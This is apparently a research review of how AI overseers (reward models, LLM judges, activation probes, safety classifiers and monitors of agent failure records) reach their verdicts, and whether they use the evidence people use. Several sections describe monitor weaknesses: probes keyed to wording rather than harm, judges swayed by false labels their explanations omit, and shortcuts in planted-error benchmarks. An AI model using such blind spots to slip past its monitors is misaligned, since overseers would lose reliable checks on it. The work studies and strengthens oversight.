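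The networks agreed only weakly with people. The researchers averaged all the human maps into one, which mostly highlighted the centre, and used it as the prediction for every picture. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people better than this fixed map did.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found a similar reversal in a larger collection of networks. Agreement was highest for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly to fool a network. Its maps explained about half of the variation in human maps. More accurate networks agreed less with people, which Linsley, Feng and Serre attribute to the networks' use of background textures, watermarks and other cues that people ignore.

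Whether this is a fault depends on why the more accurate networks rely on different evidence. Fel and colleagues think the newer networks are as likely to have really surpassed people as to be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet, whose labels contain mistakes. The maps can't show which explanation is right. The decline isn't inevitable, since Fel and colleagues reversed it by training networks on human maps.

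The training goal also matters, even when the design and data stay the same. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on different mixtures of two goals, labelling pictures and learning what is typical of the training pictures. Networks trained on the best mixture agreed more closely with the ClickMe maps than networks trained on either goal alone.

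### Do the maps show what a network uses?

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple check on importance maps. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, erasing what it had learned, and calculated the maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before. These maps mainly traced the outlines in the picture, so they looked sensible to people but could not have shown what the network had learned.

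Plain gradient maps, the kind Fel and colleagues used, did change in this test, but they measure only the effect of tiny changes to the picture. Suppose a network gives a picture a very high score for "dog", and would do so from the face or the paws alone. A slight change to either barely affects the score, so the map may show both as unimportant. Gradients can also be noisy from one pixel to the next. But Fel and colleagues found a similar decline in a test that didn't use gradient maps. People and networks had to tell whether a picture contained an animal when only some of the parts that people had marked as important were visible. Networks with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to resemble people less in how their performance improved as more of those parts became visible.

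Deletion tests check a map against the network's behaviour. The experimenter removes the regions that the map ranks highest and measures how fast the network's score falls. If removing random regions lowers the score at least as fast, the map is wrong. But the score may fall simply because the network wasn't trained on pictures with missing regions. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained networks on pictures with the regions already removed, but a retrained network may learn to use evidence that the original did not.

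Even a map that reflects the network accurately can match human attention for uninteresting reasons. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. Some described the scene, and others said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The team also trained four models to write the same kinds of description.

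Models that generate text with an LSTM, an older design, agreed with people 81–89% as much as two people agreed with each other, compared with 47–74% for models that use a transformer. But the LSTM models spread their attention widely and changed it less between the two tasks than people did. A diffuse attention map that covers the usual places can score well without following the task.

A model can also predict where people will look without relying on those places itself. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and two Gemini models predicted people's gaze better than chance. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that such predictions can change with the viewer's task. Similarly, an LLM judge may be able to identify the passage a person would find decisive but base its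 verdict on another.

### Marked passages in text

For text, people can mark the words or sentences that support a verdict. The ERASER benchmark (2020) combines several datasets with such marks. HateXplain (2021) contains social media posts in which people marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive.

A map that highlights the passages people marked is plausible, while a faithful map highlights what in fact produced the verdict. ERASER measures faithfulness with two differences in the model's score:

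sufficiency gap = score for the whole text − score for the passage alone

comprehensiveness = score for the whole text − score for the text without the passage

If a passage produced the verdict, the judge's estimate should change little when it sees only that passage and a lot when that passage is removed. Suppose an LLM judge puts the chance that an answer is wrong at 0.90, and the answer begins with an apology and later gives a wrong figure. If the wrong figure produced the verdict, the estimate should stay near 0.90 when the judge sees only the passage containing it, and fall sharply when that passage is removed. The same test can be applied to the apology.

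| Passage | Score for passage alone | Score without passage | Sufficiency gap | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the wrong figure | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| Apology | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A faithful explanation would highlight the apology, which this judge relies on, although highlighting the wrong figure would be plausible. A developer who chose explanation methods by how sensible their output looked would pick one that hides the judge's fault. HateXplain reports that models that classified posts well did not necessarily score well on plausibility and faithfulness.

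Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, measured the sufficiency gap for passages that a person had marked in beer reviews. They trained a network to predict a reviewer's rating of the beer's aroma, then gave it only the sentences marked as being about aroma. For many reviews, those sentences were not enough to preserve the network's prediction. The network had often predicted the right rating from other parts of the review.

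### Watching people read chatbot answers

Marking a passage takes deliberate effort, and people may mark what they think should matter. Eye-tracking records where they look while deciding. For the *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), 24 people read a question and two answers, one after the other, and chose the better answer. The team then compared how long readers spent on each word with how much attention several language models, including three reward models, gave it.

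The reward models' attention matched reading times better when the models received the question along with the answer, as the readers had. Reward training did not clearly make attention more human-like. The ordinary Llama 3.1 model generally matched readers better than a reward model based on it, and BERT, a much older and smaller model, matched them better still.

It is hard to conclude much about evidence from these correlations, partly because word length alone could produce some of the agreement. People look longer at long words, and the correlation between word length and reading time was 0.43. Language models split long words into several pieces, and the researchers added up the attention to those pieces. For each model, they also reported the layer that matched readers best, which may not be the layer that matters most for the score.

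A long look can also mean that a word is confusing. Readers spent slightly more time per word on the answers labelled as rejected than on the preferred ones. Those labels came from the volunteers who built the original dataset, and the new readers' choices agreed with them in only 58% of trials, where chance would give 50%. The difference in reading time is therefore weak evidence of what made these readers prefer an answer. To test that, an experimenter would have to change the words that readers looked at longest and have both the readers and the reward models judge again.

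### Finding the smallest sufficient part

Carter and colleagues also developed a method that doesn't use maps. It finds sufficient input subsets, which are small parts of the input that produce the same verdict when everything else is hidden. The method needs only the model's scores, so it works for any overseer.

Suppose an overseer estimates the chance that an answer is wrong and flags the answer if the estimate is at least 0.70. It gives 0.95 to the invented answer "Unfortunately, Canberra borders Austria." The method first hides words one at a time, each time choosing the word that lowers the estimate least when hidden.

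| Words still visible | Score if the overseer loses each word | Word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfortunately, Canberra, borders, Austria | 0.82, 0.77, 0.94, 0.78 | borders |
| Unfortunately, Canberra, Austria | 0.80, 0.76, 0.77 | Unfortunately |
| Canberra, Austria | 0.20, 0.25 | Austria |
| Canberra | 0.10 | Canberra |

It then restores the words in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. "Canberra" alone scores 0.25, and adding "Austria" raises the score to 0.80, so these two words are the first sufficient subset.

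Next, the method permanently hides both words and starts again with the remaining ones. "Unfortunately" and "borders" still score 0.75, which is above the threshold. Hiding "borders" lowers the score only to 0.74, so "Unfortunately" is a second sufficient subset. The only word left, "borders", scores 0.10, so the search stops.

The overseer therefore has two separate grounds for its verdict, the false claim and a word that often introduces bad news. Hiding one word at a time would have revealed neither, because the score stays above 0.70 whichever word is hidden. The same problem arises with an answer that has two fatal errors, and the search solves it by removing words in combination.

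The method guarantees that no single word in a subset is unnecessary, and that the verdict changes once all the subsets are hidden. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible subset, because it never revisits an earlier choice. A sufficient subset also needn't be decisive. "Unfortunately" alone is enough to trigger the flag, but deleting it from the full answer doesn't change the verdict.

In this search, ranking the words of a 300-word answer takes 300 + 299 + … + 1 = 45,150 scores, which is practical for a small reward model but requires a lot of compute for a large LLM judge. Hiding whole sentences requires much less, since an answer with 20 sentences needs only 210 scores.

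Sufficient subsets can show that two models with similar accuracy use different evidence. Carter and colleagues trained two networks of different designs on the beer reviews, and the words that were enough for one were typically not enough for the other. General praise such as "delicious" was often enough for one network, while the other relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma", which are more relevant to the rating it had to predict. *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applied the method to language models for programming work.

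### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used the same kind of search on pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. In each picture, they kept only the 5% of pixels that did most to support a network's answer, or about 51 of 1,024.

| Judge | Whole picture | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
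|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

The networks lost almost no accuracy, while the four people who took the test did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. On larger ImageNet photographs, another network needed an average of 9% of the picture to be at least 90% confident. These pixels were often near the edges. They were mainly on the plate and table for a pizza, and in the sky for a traffic light.

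The comparison favours the networks, because the search chose the pixels that best supported each network's own answer. People also need only a small part of a picture if someone chooses it for them, as the ClickMe test with 6% of the pixels showed. That test had two categories instead of ten and kept neighbouring pixels together, so the two results are only roughly comparable. The networks' subset is a problem because it means almost nothing to a person, not because it is small.

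Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain real patterns that help to predict the label. New networks trained only on the selected pixels of the training pictures reached 92–95% accuracy on the selected pixels of new pictures. However, when the team gave one ResNet18's pixels to another ResNet18 with the same design and training pictures, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%, so the selection might also reflect accidental quirks of one network.

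This second result may overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The original network selected them to support a particular label, so a new network might learn to predict that label from their positions as well as their colours.

In all three networks, sufficient subsets of pixels were smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, even though the networks were less confident when wrong. Combining several networks led to larger subsets and higher accuracy, probably because each network relied on different pixels. By analogy, an overseer's verdict might deserve a second look if a few words are enough to produce it.

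### Where recognition breaks down

In 2016 Shimon Ullman and colleagues repeatedly cropped photographs or lowered their resolution until they reached minimal images, in which people could still recognise the object but suddenly could not after any further small reduction. Linsley, Feng and Serre report that networks of the time, such as AlexNet and VGG, did not show this sudden drop, but they add that the 2016 study used very few pictures and had other limitations.

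One of these limitations is that Ullman and colleagues chose the crops by searching for the point at which people fail, and there was no reason to expect a network to fail at the same point. In 2021 Christina Funke and colleagues searched for a network's own minimal images and found a drop similar to the human one. It is therefore fairer to compare people's minimal images with the network's than to compare their responses to the same crops.

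A different way to find out what a network ignores is to build a new input that it can't tell from the original. In the study of colour, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. Jenelle Feather and colleagues made the equivalent for networks in 2023. They began with random noise and adjusted it until the network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural picture or sound. If *h* stands for those activations, the procedure minimises this difference:

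‖*h*(new input) − *h*(natural input)‖²

The network then gives the new input the same label as the original, because the later layers receive the same information. When the researchers matched a late layer, people usually couldn't recognise the result. Other networks often couldn't either, which means that much of what each network responded to was peculiar to it. Metamers from networks trained to resist adversarial examples were easier for people to recognise, which fits the high agreement between one such network and the ClickMe maps.

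A sufficient subset contains only original material, so it can't introduce strange new patterns, but hiding the rest of the picture makes the input unnatural. A metamer fills the whole picture but may rely on patterns that would never occur naturally. Both show that a network can reach its verdict without the evidence people need, but neither proves that it uses strange evidence on ordinary pictures.

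### Cutting down what an overseer receives

Xu and colleagues' deletion experiments come close to a sufficiency test. With only the question and the second half of each solution, a reward model kept about half of its small benefit. But they chose the cuts in advance, so the results don't show the smallest part that would be sufficient.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varies how much evidence an LLM judge receives. According to the paper, none of the earlier work it reviews treated the evidence as the variable. For example, some benchmarks always give the judge a source document, so they can't measure how much the document helps.

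Without such experiments, researchers may infer that models rely on the same evidence because they reach the same verdicts. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports that two reasoning models agreed on 89% of items, compared with 73% agreement between human raters, and suggests that the models look for similar features. That may be right, but two networks for beer reviews also performed similarly while relying on different words.

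A better test would swap evidence between an overseer and a person. The experimenter would find the fewest sentences that preserve each one's verdict on an answer, then give each the other's sentences. If the person's sentences are enough for the overseer, it can at least use the evidence that people find convincing. If the overseer's sentences don't convince the person, the overseer can also reach a verdict on grounds that people wouldn't accept. Carter and colleagues tried one direction with the beer reviews and the other with the tiny photographs, but never both on the same material.

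Cutting lines from a log works less well when the absence of something counts as evidence. In the server-tidying log, a careful person would approve the full safe version but might reject the deletion line alone, because it doesn't mention a backup. A monitor that flags every deletion would also reject that line. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to restore the backup lines and see whose verdict changes.

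## What evidence do monitors of AI systems use?

A record of an AI agent's work can run to more than a hundred steps, and a monitor can correctly flag failed work without finding the step that caused the failure. Several research groups now test whether models can find that step. By October 2026, the best models found it in about half of short records and a little over a third of longer ones. Human experts often disagree about which step that is, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be defensible.

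A probe gives only a score, so experimenters have to change the text to find out what the probe relies on. Some probes flagged most of the harmless requests that had the same sentence structure as harmful ones. Another study tested probes and word patterns on unsafe content that a safety classifier had missed, and the probes caught more of it.

### The step that ruined the task

Suppose a team of AI agents has to report the price of a train ticket for 3 May. At step 1, a planner asks for the price. At step 2, a browsing agent opens the timetable for 3 March by mistake. The agent copies a price from it at step 3, and a writer reports that price at step 4. The error occurred at step 2, but the wrong price appears only in steps 3 and 4.

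Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected real failures of this kind in a benchmark called Who&When. They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusted to fit. If *Z* is 1 for a failed task and 0 for a successful one, step *t* is decisive when:

*Z*(original record) = 1 and *Z*(record with step *t* corrected) = 0

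If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. Without that rule, step 4 would also be an answer in the ticket example, because the writer could have made the task succeed by looking up the right price.

This is close to the definition of decisive evidence used so far, but the correction must change the task's outcome rather than a judge's verdict. A model can therefore name the right step for a poor reason, such as that browsing agents cause most failures.

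Who&When contains records of 184 failed tasks. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm put together and have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have between 5 and 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the records and were unsure of 15–30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. Their procedure did not include running the corrected tasks to see if they would succeed.

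The models also know in advance that each task failed. A monitor in everyday use has to work that out first.

### Scores since 2025

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of prompting GPT-4o to find the decisive mistake in a record. They gave it the whole record at once, showed it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or gave it the whole record and told it to keep choosing the half that contained the mistake. With the first method, GPT-4o found the decisive step in about 13% of the shorter records, which was worse than guessing. All three methods scored close to zero on records of more than 90 steps.

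*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on the same benchmark in October 2026. The first two rows of the table come from Zhang and colleagues, with GPT-4o's best result in each column, and the other rows come from Zheng and colleagues.

| Model | Right step, shorter records | Right step, longer records | Right agent, shorter records | Right agent, longer records |
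|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o | 25.5% | 8.8% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 4B, a small open model | 7.9% | 7.1% | 27.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |

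The percentages in the newer results fit test sets of about 63 shorter and 28 longer records, so on the longer ones Opus 5 found 10 steps and Opus 4.8 found 11. With so few records, a score of 10 out of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 54%. The order of the newest models therefore means little, but their lead over GPT-4o is too large to be explained by sampling error.

All the models named the responsible agent more often than the step where the error occurred. Gemma 4B, for example, named the right agent in 61% of the longer records but the right step in only 7%. Naming the right agent is weaker evidence that a model followed the work, because a record has only a few agents and some of them fail more than others. In the Magentic-One records, the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other agent, so a model could score well by usually blaming it.

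### Late symptoms of an early mistake

An early mistake can cause later steps that look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which an agent clicked the wrong thing at step 12 and landed on an irrelevant page. Its later attempts to recover also went wrong. A monitor that judges each step separately is likely to pick one of those attempts as the original mistake.

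The team's method, SOAP, tries to trace such symptoms back to their source. It first gives each step a score *S* based on the activations of an open language model. Ordinary steps produce activations with a typical pattern, and steps that fit the pattern less well get higher scores. It then looks at how much attention the model pays to each earlier step while processing a later one, and treats this as a sign of how much the later step depends on the earlier one. The final score of a step is:

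final score = *S* + γ × (weighted average of *S* for the later steps)

The average gives more weight to later steps that depend more on the step in question, and γ sets how much later steps matter overall. The table applies this to the ticket example, using invented scores and γ = 0.6. Step 3 depends mainly on step 2, and step 4 mainly on step 3.

| Step | Score alone | Weighted average of later scores | Final score |
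|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner asks for the price | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 2. Browsing agent opens the wrong date | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3. Browsing agent copies a price | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 4. Writer reports the price | 0.80 | none | 0.80 |

Judged alone, step 4 looks worst. After the adjustment, step 2 has the highest score.

With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the right step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When records in its test set and 34.5% of the longer ones. Without the adjustment for later steps, accuracy on the shorter records was 39.2%. The adjustment added only about one percentage point on the longer records and less than half a point on a separate collection of more than 2,000 records. Late symptoms may distort the scores mainly in short records, or attention may be a poor guide to dependence in the others. As with importance maps, attention to a step doesn't prove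 that the model relied on it.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reason about the dependencies instead. Without access to the intermediate steps, the model first describes how the task should go. It then picks out steps that deviate from this description and labels the links between them, for example as introducing a new error, passing on an old one or correcting it. Finally, it judges whether fixing each remaining suspicious step would have made the task succeed.

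The best versions of FALAT found 46.0% of the steps in the shorter records and 29.1% in the longer ones. With GPT-5.4-Mini, leaving out the labelled links lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 37.3% on the shorter records and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the longer ones. Separating sources from symptoms therefore seems to help, though most failures remain unexplained. One version came within five steps of the right step in 53.4% of the longer records, which could save a person much of the search.

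With ordinary prompting, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as SOAP or FALAT. The comparison is rough because the results come from different subsets of the benchmark, and SOAP and FALAT ran on smaller or cheaper models.

### Planted errors leave traces

Labelling real failures takes experts many hours, so some researchers plant errors in agents' work so that they know the answers in advance. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to the original benchmark, contains thousands of records with planted errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RecordRoute* that a very simple program could locate most of these errors.

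The program represents each step by the words, word pairs and short character strings it contains. In training, it compares the step containing the error with the other steps in the same record and learns which features tend to mark the error. It then picks the highest-scoring step in a new record, but it cannot follow an argument or check a fact.

This program found 90.9% of the planted errors. Duan and colleagues then masked the content words and numbers, leaving punctuation, word lengths and a fixed list of function and heading words. A version trained on the masked text still found 86.8%. On a sample of 128 records, the original program found 87.5% of the errors, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had no training examples, found 67.2%.

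The planted errors must therefore affect the form of the text in ways that have little to do with what is wrong. Their position is also a clue, since always naming the last step would be right 49.4% of the time.

The traces are a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar data. When Duan and colleagues tested the program on agent systems absent from its training data, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, no better than always naming the last step. It did worse on natural failures, even after training on others from the same benchmark. It found 37.5% of the steps at fault in the shorter Who&When records and 27.1% in another collection.

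A monitor's score on planted errors is therefore poor evidence that it will find natural ones. Sonnet's 67.2% also does not show how far Sonnet followed the work and how far it responded to the same traces. An experimenter could test this by masking the content for Sonnet too, since a model that followed the work should then do much worse.

### When the activations contain the answer

Jarvers and Neumann found image networks whose middle layers responded to overall shape, although their final decisions did not. Zheng and colleagues looked for a similar mismatch in seven open language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. These models did poorly when asked for the decisive step.

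The team ran each record through a model and saved its activations at the end of every step. They trained a probe to tell the labelled steps from the others, and in new records they took the step with the highest probe score as the answer. On the shorter records, the probes found 37–48% of the steps, compared with 11–24% for each model's best prompting result. On the longer ones, they found 18–29%, compared with 4–18%. The best probe on the shorter records used activations from a 7-billion-parameter model and came within two records of Opus 5.

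Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain more information than their answers show. But the probes, unlike the prompted models, learned from labelled records. On the shorter records, the probes performed similarly to or somewhat better than the word-pattern program, which doesn't use a language model. Part of their advantage over prompting may therefore come from learning how decisive steps tend to be worded in this benchmark.

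The team then tried to get the information into the models' answers, by a procedure they call grafting. It uses attention heads, the components of a language model that decide which earlier text to draw on. The procedure has three stages:

1. In the training records, find up to five heads that most often pay the most attention to the labelled step. In a new record, each of these "locator" heads votes for the step it attends to most.
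2. Find up to five "writer" heads that contribute most to the step number in the model's answer.
3. Push the output of the writer heads towards the step number that won the vote.

If *z* is the output of a writer head and *v* is the direction that favours the winning number, the last stage changes *z* to:

*z* + β × (‖*z*<sub>all</sub>‖ / ‖*v*‖) × *v*

Here β sets the strength of the push, and the ratio scales the push to the size of *z*<sub>all</sub>, the combined output of all the heads in that layer.

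Grafting found more steps than any of the three kinds of prompting for all seven models, on both shorter and longer records. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved from 23.8% to 38.1% on the shorter records.

This experiment goes further than probing because the locator heads are part of the model. But a strong enough push would make the model name whatever step won the vote. So the improvement shows that some heads attend to the right step fairly often, but not that the model would have used this attention to judge the work without the push. The difference may not matter to developers as long as the answers improve.

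### What the monitor receives

Who&When records what each agent wrote but leaves out much of what it received, such as its instructions and messages. If an agent searched for the wrong year, a reader may be unable to tell whether it misread its instructions or followed bad ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that developers could not reliably find the cause of the failure from the outputs alone in at least 21% of Who&When cases. Even a perfect reader would have to guess on those cases, so a score much above 80% would be suspicious.

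Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark that includes the missing inputs and covers 220 natural failures from three agent systems. They then tested reliance directly by withholding parts of the record from a monitor and measuring how much worse it did. The monitor was an agent that could search the record itself.

| What the monitor received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
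| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system and task | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The monitor relied heavily on the inputs to find the step, as a person presumably would, but relied on them much less to find the agent. Without the inputs or the description, it still named the right agent more than half the time.

Chen and colleagues also let a monitor re-run the system from a suspected step to test whether changing it made a difference. Accuracy at finding the right step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, so missing information accounted for more of the errors than the lack of experiments did. Even with the added information and the re-runs, the monitor still missed about two-thirds of the steps.

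### How far people agree on the step

TraceElephant also shows that which step counts as decisive depends on the definition. Suppose that in the ticket example, a fifth agent must check the date before the team reports a price, and it misses the error. The decisive step is still the browsing agent opening the wrong date under the rule in Who&When, but it is the failed check under the rule in TraceElephant, because the task could still have succeeded until then. Both rules are reasonable, but a monitor that follows one will score badly when judged by the other.

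People who share a definition can still disagree. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, agreement between experts was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Experts agreed less when they could mark as many steps as they liked. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently judged every step of 289 failed records. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as causing the failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one expert marked a step, each of the other two had about a 48% chance of marking it too.

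Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have worked. In one example, one expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Experts with such different expectations may disagree about whether a given step is a mistake.

In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with one right answer make models look worse than they are. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model blamed them, and compared that ranking with one based on how many experts had marked each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer records and 0.79 on the shorter ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31, respectively.

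The models clearly did better than chance, but this measure gives partial credit, so any judge would score higher on it than on exact accuracy. There is also no human score for comparison. If one expert's marks matched the other experts' ranking no better than Sonnet's did, Sonnet would be as good as an expert by this measure. If the expert's marks matched it much better, the low scores on other benchmarks would reflect a real weakness.

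### Reading a record and re-running it

An error is decisive if correcting that step and continuing the task would lead to success. Testing this takes an experiment, but most monitors and annotators only read the record and predict the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader can't distinguish a cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They want researchers to save the state of a task partway through, change only what the agent is told about its history, and let it continue.

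Restoring a run from a saved state is easy to get wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 tasks partway through in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each and continued them with a fixed procedure. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 tasks when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies only with one another would therefore have missed the problem, which was that the saved state left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they included it, every copy matched the original.

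Changing the history can also reveal which cues affect a model's judgement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or memory. The change of source raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. A model that judged only the claim's content would have corrected it equally often in either place.

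The same technique would work on monitors. An experimenter could correct the decisive step in a record, adjust the later steps to fit, and run the monitor again. If the monitor still flagged that step, it must have been responding to something other than the error.

### A control for wording

A probe meant to detect harmful requests may learn to recognize the form such requests tend to take rather than the harm in them. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless while keeping their grammar and length. A probe that relies on harm should not flag the rewritten requests.

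One probe, trained on activations from Google's small open model Gemma 3, correctly classified 99.0% of the original test requests but only 24.4% of the harmless versions, wrongly flagging the rest as harmful. So for most of these requests, the harmful content was not decisive for the probe's verdict. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 24 combinations of models and training data, and accuracy on the harmless versions never exceeded 37%.

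The training data may explain much of this. The harmful requests came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, so they differed in form as well as in harmfulness. The networks for detecting COVID-19 had the same problem. Training on harmless requests of the same form would have made the probe more likely to learn the difference in content.

The result therefore applies to probes trained in this way and may not apply to those that companies use. Wang and colleagues did not show the harmless versions to people. People would presumably have cleared nearly all of them, assuming GPT-4o had removed the harm completely.

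### Probes that correct a classifier

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) found that probes can use more than wording. The study used three existing safety classifiers, which label an exchange between a user and a chatbot as safe or unsafe. An operator's policy may differ from what a classifier learned to flag, so Sandoval and Topcu trained probes on the classifier's activations to estimate whether each verdict was wrong under that policy.

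The system uses one probe for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones, because a wrong "safe" verdict misses a violation, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something acceptable. It reverses a verdict if the relevant probe puts the chance that the verdict is correct below one half.

Across the three classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe exchanges that the classifiers had passed. With the probes added, the system blocked acceptable exchanges less often in three of the six combinations of classifier and dataset, but in the worst case the rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

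Sandoval and Topcu compared the activation probes with one version that received only word patterns from the text and another that received only the classifier's own score. Both versions caught fewer of the missed exchanges than the activation probes in all twelve comparisons, with the word-pattern version catching between 3% and 59%. When a classifier misses an unsafe exchange, it often scores it as clearly safe, so the score is little help in finding the error, but the classifier's activations can still contain signs of the problem.

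This is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues because their probes had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, while those of Sandoval and Topcu had to find a classifier's mistakes. A classifier probably already gets exchanges with obvious warning signs right, so word patterns would be less useful for finding its mistakes.

A probe that outperforms word patterns doesn't necessarily rely on the evidence a person would use, because it could be responding to another feature of the text that word counts miss. The probes were also trained on labels that GPT-5-Nano assigned by applying the policy, so they may have picked up its labeling tendencies. When Sandoval and Topcu scored the corrected verdicts against human labels instead, average agreement improved in four of the six combinations. Testing whether the probes rely on wording would require a control like the one with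 harmless requests.

Two of the three classifiers were also worse at catching replies that agreed to a harmful request but contained nothing explicitly harmful than at catching the violations they had learned to flag. The third, whose training covered such replies, caught 91% of them on one dataset, so this weakness seems to come from what the classifiers had learned to count as a violation.

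## Do an overseer's stated reasons match people's, and are they its real reasons?

Unlike a probe, an LLM judge can give reasons for its verdict. Researchers can compare these reasons with experts' reasons, and they can edit the answer being judged to test whether a stated reason affected the verdict. The two tests can give different results, because a judge can list an expert's reasons after reaching its verdict on other grounds.

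In a comparison of 19 models, the best gave only about 40% of the reasons that experts gave. False labels, such as a made-up date, changed many of the automated judges' verdicts, but the judges' explanations rarely mentioned the labels. When researchers edited patients' records to remove the reasons systems had given for rejecting the patients from medical trials, 27% to 65% of the verdicts changed, depending on the system.

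### Matching a judge's reasons to an expert's

Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the earlier example of the advertising slogans, measure how many of an expert's reasons a judge also gives. They call this rationale consistency. Their examples come from HelpSteer3, a collection in which experts chose the better of two answers and explained why. The team drew 250 examples from each of four areas, including general conversation and code. The procedure has five steps:

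1. GPT-5 splits the expert's explanation into separate points and drops vague remarks and repetitions. The team kept examples with three to seven points.
2. The judge compares the same two answers and lists its five most important reasons before giving a verdict.
3. Another language model compares the expert's points with the judge's reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. A reason too general to locate the fault scores 0.
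4. A program pairs points with reasons so that each appears in at most one pair and the total score is as high as possible.
5. The total, divided by the number of expert points, is the judge's score for that example.

The final measure is the average over all the examples:

rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of expert points)

The pairing rule stops a judge from earning credit several times for one broad reason. Suppose a judge writes that the slogans "are too long and never name the product". This reason scores 1.0 against the expert's point about the limit and 0.8 against the point about the name. The judge also writes that "every slogan runs over", which scores 0.9 against the limit. The best pairing matches the first reason with the name and the second with the limit, for a total of 1.7. With four expert points, the judge scores 1.7 / 4, or about 0.43.

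In the actual example, both models chose the same winner as the expert, but o3 scored 0.75, missing only the expert's objection to hashtags, and o3-mini scored 0.

### What a score of 0.4 means

The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency, and models with similar accuracy often had very different scores. o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro despite similar accuracy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best judges may do better.

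Since a language model does the matching, the team repeated the scoring with a different one. The two sets of scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). The choice of matching model therefore made little difference, but this comparison doesn't show whether people would have accepted the same matches.

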